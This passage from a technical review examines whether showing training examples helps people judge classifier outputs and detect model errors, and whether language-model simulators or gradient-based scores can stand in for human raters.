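The sample is also hard to judge. The study was an unpaid online form with three images from each dataset, so the ImageNet result rests on three images however many people took part. Borycki and colleagues don't say how many people filled in the form. If chance was 50%, the accuracy and p-value fit roughly 60 to 80 answers, which could be 20 to 27 people answering three questions each.

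*ProDG* compares its 73% with 57% for an earlier method, EPIC, and 59% for another, InfoDisent. The EPIC figure matches the one Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *EPIC* from their own study. In that study, people chose between explanations for the classifier's two most likely classes, which often resemble each other, so the task was probably harder. The standard deviations also suggest that the figures aren't comparable. EPIC's is 0.5, as expected for single right-or-wrong answers, but InfoDisent's is 0.15, which is possible only for averages over several answers. The table therefore can't show that people do better with generated prototypes than with real ones.

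People did compare the three methods directly when they chose the explanation they thought best. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). Borycki and colleagues report significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but none between ProDG and EPIC. That can't be right, because their test applies the same threshold to every pair, and ProDG and EPIC have the largest gap in rank. They probably misread their diagram, in which a line joins methods that do not differ significantly. If so, people preferred ProDG to EPIC, and the study found no clear difference between ProDG and InfoDisent.

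## Do training examples help people tell when the model is wrong?

In Glasgow's baseball study, neighbours made people slightly better at predicting the classifier's output but worse at labelling the photographs themselves. People who make decisions with a model's help need the labelling skill, because they can already see the model's output and have to decide whether to accept it.

Predicting a model's output and noticing when it is wrong can conflict. In the running example, a person who follows the five training examples will succeed at forward simulation but misjudge whether the reviewer liked the film. If an explanation always convinced people that the output was true, they would predict the output every time but never notice an error.

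### How to measure overreliance

Studies usually measure overreliance by how often people's final decision matches the model's when the model is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, point out that this also counts people who would have made the same mistake on their own. They describe a remedy that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023: ask people for a decision before they see the model's output and again afterward. Switching from a correct answer to the model's wrong one is then counted as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer after seeing the model's correct one as underreliance.

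Researchers have to measure both, because examples that make people suspicious of every output will reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgement. When people can only accept or reject an output, a single number covers both mistakes:

discrimination = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

It is 0 for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 percentage points for someone who never makes a mistake. Unlike overall accuracy, it doesn't automatically change when researchers include more of the model's errors.

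### Do results on prediction tasks carry over to decisions?

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues gave the same explanations to people doing each kind of task. They simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. It was right about 18 of 24 photographs. They explained each output with either four photographs of plates the AI supposedly found similar or a list of ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

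In the prediction task, 183 online workers saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation based on either example plates or ingredients, then predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Because they knew the true fat content, they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its decision correctly 40% of the time with example plates and 41% with ingredients.

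In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Those who worked alone were right 46% of the time, those who saw only the AI's recommendation 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. Everyone in the last group saw example plates for half the questions and ingredients for the other half. When the AI was right, they scored 78% with example plates and 81% with ingredients, which was not a significant difference. When it was wrong, they scored 63% with example plates and 48% with ingredients (p = .01).

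There was no significant difference between the explanations in the prediction task, but people caught more errors with example plates in the decision task. These results probably conflict, though a significant result and a non-significant one don't always. The 15-point advantage in the decision task has a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 points, calculated from the reported test statistic. In the prediction task, nearly three times as many people saw explanations, and the advantage was −1 point. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

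They attribute the discrepancy to attention. People predicting an AI's decision from an explanation have to study the explanation, but people making their own decisions can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. People in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs, so people in the decision task may have skipped the lists more often.

The study is weaker evidence about real training examples, because the researchers made up the explanations. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone who compared the example plates with the photograph could see the mistake. A real model's nearest training examples may not make its mistakes so clear. People who saw explanations also did no better overall than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

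### When the wrong class looks like the right one

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a real image classifier and its training images. The 320 lay raters saw an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was correct. About half judged everyday images from ImageNet, and the rest judged dogs of 120 breeds. Some raters saw only this information, while others also saw a heat map or the three nearest neighbours, which always came from the class the classifier predicted.

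Before each question, every rater saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The group without neighbours was therefore close to a control group shown random examples of that class. The comparison tests whether adding examples that resemble the image being classified helps.

The table shows the percentage of correct judgements. A third of the images were natural ones that the classifier got right, a third were natural ones it got wrong, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. The figures for natural images come from *Appendix for The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. The adversarial figures are calculated from the other averages.

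| | ImageNet, confidence only | ImageNet, with neighbours | Dogs, confidence only | Dogs, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72.44 | 76.08 | 61.71 | 57.20 |
| Natural, classifier right | 85.62 | 89.28 | 75.14 | 79.56 |
| Natural, classifier wrong | 60.80 | 63.33 | 41.71 | 33.01 |
| Adversarial, classifier wrong | about 71 | about 75 | about 68 | about 58 |
| Discrimination on natural images | 46 | 53 | 17 | 13 |

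Seeing neighbouring training images helped people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones on ImageNet, but on dog images it made them more likely to accept a label whether it was correct or wrong. On natural dog images, raters who saw neighbours accepted 4 percentage points more of the correct labels and 9 points more of the wrong ones. The harm was greatest on adversarial dog images.

Based on the reported standard deviations, the 95% interval is about 0 to 7 points for the gain on ImageNet and −10 to +1 points for the change on dogs. The loss on dogs was significant in a different test in the paper. The two effects differ by 8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 15, so the evidence that neighbours have different effects on the two kinds of image is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone.

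The reason is probably that people check whether the image looks like the three neighbours, and accept the label if it does. This works when the classifier confuses things that people can easily tell apart. For example, it labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, but the bird lacked the blue and orange pattern that lorikeets have. But when it labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the neighbours were malamutes that looked much like the dog, and few lay raters could see the difference.

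Choosing the nearest images can make this worse. Three random malamutes might include one whose face or coat is obviously different from the Eskimo dog's. A neighbour search picks the malamutes closest to the Eskimo dog in the classifier's representation, so it tends to leave out the images that would reveal the error. Also showing neighbours from the classifier's second-choice breed might help, because people could then compare the dog with both breeds.

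The proportion of errors in a test also affects whether neighbours appear to help. The model's label was wrong for two thirds of the images, so a rater who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than either group in the table scored on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for natural dog images in their usual proportions, and got 76.45% with confidence alone and 82.88% with neighbours. With that mix of images, neighbours do seem to help.

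However, the classifier was right on 82.5% of the images in that mix, so a rater who accepted every label would have done about as well as the neighbour group. Accepting only the labels with a confidence of at least 0.4 would have scored 84.6%. People shown neighbours scored higher only because they accepted more correct labels, and they still caught fewer of the classifier's errors.

The researchers also tested 11 experts in machine learning on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, almost the same as lay raters, and the five who saw heat maps averaged 68.00%. With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about −2 to 19 points. None of the experts worked without an explanation or judged dog breeds, so the study doesn't show whether expertise protects people from misleading neighbours. Expertise in dogs would probably matter more than expertise in machine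 learning.

### Lawyers' work and influential contracts

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recruited people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal jobs. Each participant received six non-disclosure agreements, which average about 1,650 words. For each agreement, they had up to seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with it, contradicted it or concerned something it didn't discuss. They could also choose to see the answer and confidence of Flan-T5, a language model that the researchers had trained further for this task.

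The study compared five versions of the task, with 35 to 40 people in each. In one version, people answered, saw the three training examples that most influenced the model's answer, and then answered again. The researchers chose these examples with a form of influence function. They showed each example's label and highlighted its important words so that people didn't have to read three more contracts in full. A second version showed no explanation, and a third highlighted important words in the contract people were judging. People in all three versions received feedback after their final answer.

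| | Feedback only | Feedback and influential examples | Feedback and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right when the model was right | 84.2% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| People right when the model was wrong | 26.9% | 15.4% | 14.8% |

The examples seemed to make people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the second row rests on very little data because the model made few errors. The percentages fit 7 correct answers out of 26 with feedback only, and 4 out of 26 with influential examples. About 26 errors per version is plausible, because each version had around 220 answers and the model is wrong on about 12% of statements when the three labels are equally common.

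The drop of 11.5 points would then be a difference of three answers. Its 95% interval runs from about −34 to +10 points, even if we treat every answer as independent. In the two remaining versions, which had neither explanations nor feedback, people were right on 28.1% and 14.3% of the model's errors. This accuracy therefore varied as much between two versions without examples as it did when the researchers added examples.

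The two versions also differed in how often people saw the model's answer. In the version with only feedback, people chose to reveal it for an average of 3.6 of the 6 contracts. The screen with the influential examples appears to have shown it to everyone. People may have followed the model more with the examples just because they saw its answer more often.

No group saw three random training contracts, so the study can't show whether the choice of examples mattered. Results were almost the same with highlights as with influential examples, which suggests people may have responded to having an explanation of any kind.

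The answer key contained mistakes too. In a second, smaller study, 43 participants judged statements that the model had got wrong according to the key. Several objected to the feedback, and one of the researchers then reviewed 29 of these cases and changed the key's answer in 11. The review favoured participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. On the 29 cases, participants' F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The model's rose from 0% to 27.3%, because some of its answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

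This matters for the main study because people who accept a correct output haven't overrelied on the model, even if the answer key marks it wrong. If a quarter of the 26 supposed errors were correct outputs, six or seven items in each version would belong in the other row of the table, which is more than enough to change a result that depends on three answers.

### Examples that display the model's own mistakes

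In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that examples reduced overreliance. Half of their 26 participants judged from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half judged a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's output, seeing feature-based explanations for eight and example-based explanations for the other eight. The model was right on ten of the 16.

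The feature-based explanations showed how much each part of the record or each word contributed to the output. The example-based ones showed the two nearest neighbours in the training set, each with its true label and the model's output for it. In both tasks, people were right on 71% of cases when they saw examples, compared with 61% and 64% when they saw feature-based explanations. They had scored about 60% on their own, and the model scored 62.5%.

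When the model was right, people gave the correct answer in 114 of 130 cases with each kind of explanation, so the whole advantage of examples came from cases where the model was wrong. The paper gives enough detail to group these cases by what the neighbours showed.

| Cases where the model was wrong | Right when working alone | Right with the output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation (78 cases) | 31 (40%) | 16 (21%) |
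| Examples (78 cases) | 38 (49%) | 34 (44%) |
| Examples, model wrong on both neighbours (23 cases) | 15 (65%) | 20 (87%) |
| Examples, model right on at least one neighbour (55 cases) | 23 (42%) | 14 (25%) |

If the model had misjudged both neighbours, people nearly always rejected its output and got the case right. In the other 55 cases, their accuracy fell from 42% to 25%, almost the same drop as with feature-based explanations. Examples prevented overreliance only when they showed the model's mistakes. The contrast is large, though the groups are small and contain repeated answers from the same people.

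The warning also appeared only when the model was wrong. The model had misjudged both neighbours in 23 of the 78 cases where it was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. On the income task, someone who accepted every output except those with this warning would have scored 75%, more than the participants did. Chen and colleagues note that copying the nearest neighbour's true label would have scored only 63% on that task. The useful information was the model's record on similar cases, which a simple rule could use without careful reading.

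This warning works only if the model makes mistakes on its own training data. A neural network that fits its training set almost perfectly would appear to be right about nearly every neighbour, even when it is wrong about the input itself. Neighbours from held-out data would give a fairer measure of its accuracy, but they would not show what the model learned from.

The study has other limits. No group saw the model's output without an explanation, so we can't tell whether examples are better than no explanation. Participants judged every case twice, and nobody judged them twice without the model, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Participants also had to think aloud. In a small study, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who thought aloud had preferences more like those in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

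Chen's group also suggests that examples particularly help people who know little about the subject. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But regression to the mean could also explain this gain, so the evidence is weak.

### What could explain the conflict?

The table shows accuracy with examples, followed by accuracy in the comparison condition.

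| Study | Compared with | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredient lists | 78% and 81% | 63% and 48% |
| Chen and colleagues | Feature-based explanations | 88% and 88% | 44% and 21% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, natural ImageNet images | Confidence only | 89% and 86% | 63% and 61% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, natural dog images | Confidence only | 80% and 75% | 33% and 42% |
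| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Feedback only | 86% and 84% | 15% and 27% |

The studies may conflict partly because they compared examples with different things. The two studies with the largest reductions in overreliance compared examples with another explanation, and feature-based explanations can themselves increase overreliance. The other comparisons were with no explanation. In the dog study, on natural images that the classifier got wrong, people scored 33.0% with neighbours, 32.5% with one kind of heat map and 41.7% with neither. Comparing only the first two groups would have made neighbours seem harmless.

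The comparison can't explain everything, because neighbours had different effects on ImageNet and dogs even with the same control. What people could learn from the examples better explains that difference. On ImageNet, and in the food study, a wrong output often came with examples that looked wrong to an ordinary person. With dogs it didn't, and people couldn't spot an error from the neighbours' labels because all three neighbours belonged to the predicted class.

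Chen and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes on neighbouring examples. Those mistakes could warn people that the model might be wrong, even when they couldn't tell how closely the examples resembled the case they were judging. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why Wang and Yin (2021), who showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature-based explanations did.

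Differences between raters are harder to assess. Most of Chen's participants worked with machine learning often, and may have known that a model's mistakes on similar cases are a bad sign. But the study found no significant effect of background, and with 26 people it could have detected only a very large one. With neighbours, Nguyen's machine learning experts scored almost the same as lay raters. The legal workers knew contract law, but that doesn't let anyone compare four contracts in a few minutes.

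Paying more attention doesn't seem to be enough either. Hashemi Chaleshtori's group tried to encourage careful thought by making people spend at least 90 seconds on each contract and wait before they could choose to see the model's answer. People still missed most of the model's errors. The food study took no such measures, yet ordinary online workers caught more errors when they saw example plates.

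One experiment could separate the two most likely causes, which are the model's record on the neighbours and the neighbours' resemblance to the input. Raters would judge the model's outputs for classes that are easy to tell apart, such as everyday objects, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as dog breeds. They would see neighbours either with or without the model's output for each neighbour. Another group would see only the model's output and confidence for the input, to test whether either version is better than no examples. If the model's record matters most, showing it should help on both dog breeds and everyday objects. If resemblance matters most, neighbours should help on everyday objects with or without the record.

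For the film-review classifier, showing the record would take one extra column with the classifier's own output for each of the five supporting reviews. Suppose it labels the fifth review, "Cheap, silly and a pleasure from start to finish", as negative, although the training label is positive. From the training labels alone, a moderator would see four negative reviews and one positive. The extra column would let them see that the classifier has already mislabeled a positive review that calls a film cheap.

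## Can language models or automatic scores replace human raters?

Researchers can't run a human study for each of the dozens of design choices, such as whether to show the classifier's own output beside each training review. A language model could replace the human raters. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of rater in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Ten people worked 40 hours each, at $320 per person, and together answered 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes and $1.73 per prompt. At that pace, people would need more than 19,000 hours to answer all 18,000 test questions under each of five conditions. With GPT-4 as the rater, the evaluation took about a day.

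### How a language model plays the rater

The benchmark explains how two small language models answer yes/no questions about invented dilemmas, such as whether to delay a life-saving medicine because producing it harms the environment. These questions have no correct answer, so a simulator (a language model that plays the rater) can't predict the answers just by solving the questions. The procedure has six steps:

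1. Put a large set of questions to the model being explained, and record the probability it gives to "yes" each time.
2. For each test question, find the ten most similar questions in that set.
3. Write a prompt with those ten questions, the model's probability for each and an explanation of each answer.
4. Add the test question without an explanation, and ask the simulator to reason step by step and predict the model's probability of "yes".
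5. Compare the prediction with the model's actual probability.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the same ten questions and probabilities but no explanations.

The difference between the two scores is the effect of the explanations. If the actual probability is y and the simulator predicts p, the main measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = y · log(y/p) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

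A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 0.6 when the actual probability is 0.8 scores about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average prediction error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: the model's own written reasons, two kinds of important-word list, and counterfactuals. With these, the errors were 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method consistently improved prediction. The largest improvement they highlight came from counterfactuals, which lowered the error from 0.19 to 0.15 for one model on one topic. But 12 topics, two models and four methods make 96 comparisons, and a few would look good by chance.

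None of these explanations used the models' training examples. The closest was the counterfactual, a similar question to which the model had given a clearly different answer. Because that question came from the benchmark, it showed how the model behaves rather than what it learned from.

### What does it mean when a simulator finds no effect?

Explanations may fail to help a simulator because they contain nothing useful or because the simulator can't use them. To tell these apart, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula that they could explain completely. The error of GPT-4, the simulator, fell from 0.54 without explanations to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and 0.16 with its exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use an explanation that spelled out how to calculate the answer, though not always correctly. In one printed example,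 it calculated a weighted sum of −1.24 and converted it to a probability of 0.775 instead of the correct 0.22.

The human check used 375 questions from five topics. People saw the same ten examples as GPT-4, with one of the four kinds of explanation or none. Across the five topics, no explanation made a clear difference to either people or GPT-4. Mills's group counts this agreement as support for the benchmark, but a simulator that ignored every explanation would have agreed with people just as well.

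The results did differ on questions about hiring, where written reasons and lists of important words helped people but made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 also predicted the models' output better than people did in almost every comparison. Mills and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is more likely to miss a real effect than to show one that doesn't exist. That is a serious weakness in a screening tool, because researchers would discard useful explanations before testing them on people.

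The result also depends on which simulator researchers choose. On three topics, one model's written reasons lowered the error from 0.15 to 0.12 when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the simulator, but only from 0.09 to 0.08 with GPT-4.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

When questions have correct answers, a simulator can ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested for this shortcut using text classifiers. Their four simulators were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. In each run, a simulator could learn from 20 texts shown with the classifier's outputs before predicting the outputs for 20 others. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts.

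To detect the shortcut, they gave simulators a prompt with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, leaving out the classifier's outputs and any explanations. Simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so these simulators matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.

This could happen because the simulator and the classifier misclassify the same texts. Wrong labels in the dataset may also contribute. If a positive review is mislabelled "negative", a classifier that answers "positive" counts as wrong, and any simulator that classifies the review correctly will match that answer. Selecting half of the test items from the classifier's errors makes such mislabelled texts more common in the test.

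Adding explanations often left the predictions unchanged, and the content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For example, one classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as signs against that label. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when the simulator would disagree, generally lowered its score.

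With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, some explanations produced small but statistically significant gains. Two of the other simulators gave similar results, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern. The gains were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues therefore suspect that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and adjust their answers slightly, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the explanations go unused. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently.

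Film reviews are a particularly bad subject for these simulators. On one set, they gave the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, so on balanced items an explanation could hardly improve their predictions. In the running case, such a simulator could read all five supporting reviews and still answer "positive", because the reviewer plainly enjoyed the film.

### Hiding the names of the classes

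ConSim, an earlier test that Poché and colleagues replicated, replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2", which was meant to block the shortcut. A simulator that doesn't know which class is which should do no better than chance until it learns something from the examples or explanations.

However, an explanation can score well just by revealing which name belongs to which class. To show this, Poché's group made an explanation that only lists the name of each class (Class_0 is "surgeon", and so on). It contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat all the real concept-based methods when the names were hidden.

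Training examples would reveal what the label names mean just as easily. If "Dull from start to finish" is labelled Class_1, the simulator can infer that Class_1 means negative. Five random labelled reviews would usually reveal this too. Almost any set of examples would then seem very helpful compared with a no-example condition, where the simulator performs at chance level. Random examples with the same mix of labels are a much better control, because they reveal the meaning of the names about equally well.

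The study tested concepts, important words and written reasons as explanations, not training examples. Its 20 learning texts came from test data and appeared in prompts both with and without explanations.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, choosing tasks that language models can't easily solve, and including an explanation that only leaks the labels. They also recommend selecting extra items that the classifier got wrong. Researchers who do this should check those items' true labels by hand, for the reason given above.

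### Training a model to stand in for people

Researchers can also train a stand-in model on the explanations instead of putting them in a prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, measures simulatability this way for three kinds of highlighting (single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases). Its tasks are fact-checking and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It does not study training examples as explanations.

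Little evidence links this measure to people. The thesis relies on the correlation with judged usefulness, which Hase and Bansal's data barely support. It also scores how well the highlights match words that people marked as important, but that score can't show whether the stand-in gains as much from the highlights as a person would.

Prompted and trained simulators can also disagree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A prompted simulator, GPT-5-mini, was given a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across three models.

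| Explanation | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most important sentence in the passage | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Hong and Roth then trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with and without explanations. The two kinds of simulator agreed most on step-by-step reasoning. For important words and sentences, the correlation between their results was weak or negative. Each correlation appears to be calculated from only six numbers (two overlapping measures of accuracy for each of three models), so the disagreement could be partly noise.

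Their most useful control gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that helps predict any of these models' answers. Studies of training examples could use the same control by showing people examples selected for a different classifier. If those helped just as much, people would be learning about the task from the examples rather than about how the classifier behaves.

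This study didn't test training examples either. Hong and Roth leave open how closely simulators match people, and their study with 28 volunteers can't show this because it used different questions.

### Scoring the selected examples without any rater

The selection relevance score evaluates training examples without people or a simulator. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) start from the test gradient of the output being explained, as influence functions do, and test how well the gradients of the selected training examples can reconstruct it.

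Let g be the gradient of the output and a₁ to aₖ the gradients of the k selected examples. The reconstruction is a weighted average:

ĝ = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₖaₖ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that a reader could take them as each example's relative importance. The score is then

selection relevance = average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − ĝ‖²

The ratio is the squared length of the gradient divided by the squared error of the reconstruction. Schoenegger and Roth report ten times its base-10 logarithm, in decibels. At 0 dB, the examples do no better than a reconstruction of all zeros. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and at −10 dB it is ten times that length.

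They tested three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each of 1,000 test inputs, they selected 1, 5, 10 or 25 of about 86,600 training examples, using three ranking methods. DataInf and LESS both use gradients. DataInf approximates influence functions, and LESS measures how similar the gradients are. BM25 is a keyword search. The table shows average scores in decibels when ten training examples were selected.

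| Examples selected | DataInf | LESS | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most supportive (or most word overlap) | −21.5 | −21.8 | +22.2 |
| The same, adjusted for coverage (best setting) | −18.2 | −18.4 | +30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential (or least word overlap) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The ten examples that DataInf and LESS ranked as most supportive did much worse than ten random ones, as did the examples with the largest influence in either direction. Keyword search did far better than both gradient methods, which is another reason for human studies to include examples found by word overlap.

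The coverage-based alternative tries to avoid showing the same thing several times. It takes the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks from them one at a time, favouring examples that resemble candidates the selection doesn't yet represent. The coverage of a selection S is

F(S) = Σ (similarity of candidate i to the most similar example in S), summed over all candidates

A setting called λ balances coverage against influence. In the running example, "A plot full of holes and a script full of clichés" and "The story has holes you could drive a bus through" make almost the same point, so this method might replace one of them. It improved the scores of DataInf and LESS by about 3 dB, but both still scored far below random selection.

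### What a low score means

The very negative score of the most supportive examples is weaker evidence about their relevance than it seems. Scores can fall below 0 dB because the weights must add up to 1, which penalises long gradients. If the weights could take any value, setting them all to zero would give exactly 0 dB, so no selection would score lower.

Suppose the output's gradient has a length of 2 and the selection contains a single example, whose weight must therefore be 1. If the example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the output's but has a length of 20, the error is 18 and the score is 4/324, or −19 dB. An unrelated example with a gradient close to zero scores much higher, about 0 dB, because its error is only about 2.

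Something similar probably happened in the experiments. At −21.5 dB, the squared error is about 140 times the squared gradient, so the reconstruction must typically be at least ten times as long as the gradient it should match. The least influential examples may have scored best only because their gradients were short. Schoenegger and Roth see these examples' high rank as desirable, since removing them is least likely to change the model's output. But examples with no information would also score just under 0 dB. Rescaling all the gradients to the same length before the reconstruction would show how much of the deficit is due to length.

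To validate the score, they trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and checked whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation with selection relevance was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among selections above 0 dB. Every strategy based on DataInf or LESS averaged below 0 dB with ten examples, so the score gives little information about which of those selections is better.

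No people took part, so even a high score shows only that the examples are relevant to the model. Two reviews can have similar gradients for reasons that no reader would notice. The score also doesn't check for label copying, so five reviews that just repeat the predicted label might score well. It could help researchers decide which selections to test on people, but it can't predict the results of those tests.

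### What would justify a substitute?

A simulator can replace people in a study of training examples only if it responds to the examples as people do. To check this, researchers would give people and the simulator the same items under the same conditions, including one with no examples and one with random examples that have matching labels. They would then compare how much the supporting examples help people and the simulator. The figures in this table are invented.

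| | Random examples with matching labels | Supporting examples | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 66% | 63% | 6 points |
| Simulator A | 63% | 63% | 63% | 0 points |
| Simulator B | 78% | 84% | 81% | 6 points |

Simulator A has the same average accuracy as people but would lead researchers to reject useful examples. Simulator B is 18 percentage points more accurate than people and would lead researchers to conclude correctly that the examples are useful. Researchers should decide in advance whether to compare gains from the examples in percentage points or in log-odds, because B's gain is larger than people's in log-odds (0.39 against 0.26).

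One matching gain would not be enough to validate a simulator. With the equivalent of 870 independent human responses per condition, the margin of error on the six-point gain is about 4.5 points either way, so a simulator that gained two points or ten would also fit the data. Validation requires several kinds of examples, including some that clearly help people and some that mislead them. The simple formula from Mills and colleagues would have been ideal for this, but they used it only with GPT-4, not with people.

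Researchers should also compare the gains separately for the classifier's correct outputs and its errors. In the Bayesian teaching study, explanations raised people's accuracy on one and lowered it on the other, so a simulator could match the overall gain while getting both parts wrong. A final test would use a selection method that played no part in choosing the simulator or its prompt, because researchers want to use the simulator for methods they haven't yet tested on people.

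Thousands of runs of one simulator can't replace thousands of raters, because repeated answers from the same language model resemble each other far more than answers from different people do. With randomness switched off, they should be almost identical. Extra runs on new reviews show how the result varies between reviews, but a different simulator may still give a different result. Even three simulators are a small sample, and in tests by Poché and colleagues, three simulators agreed on about 85% of their predictions.

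Simulators are useful for preparing a human study even before anyone has done this check. Researchers could have a simulator predict the film-review classifier's output for every planned review without the training examples. If it is right 90% of the time, raters may not need the examples either, and the researchers can look for harder reviews before they pay anyone.
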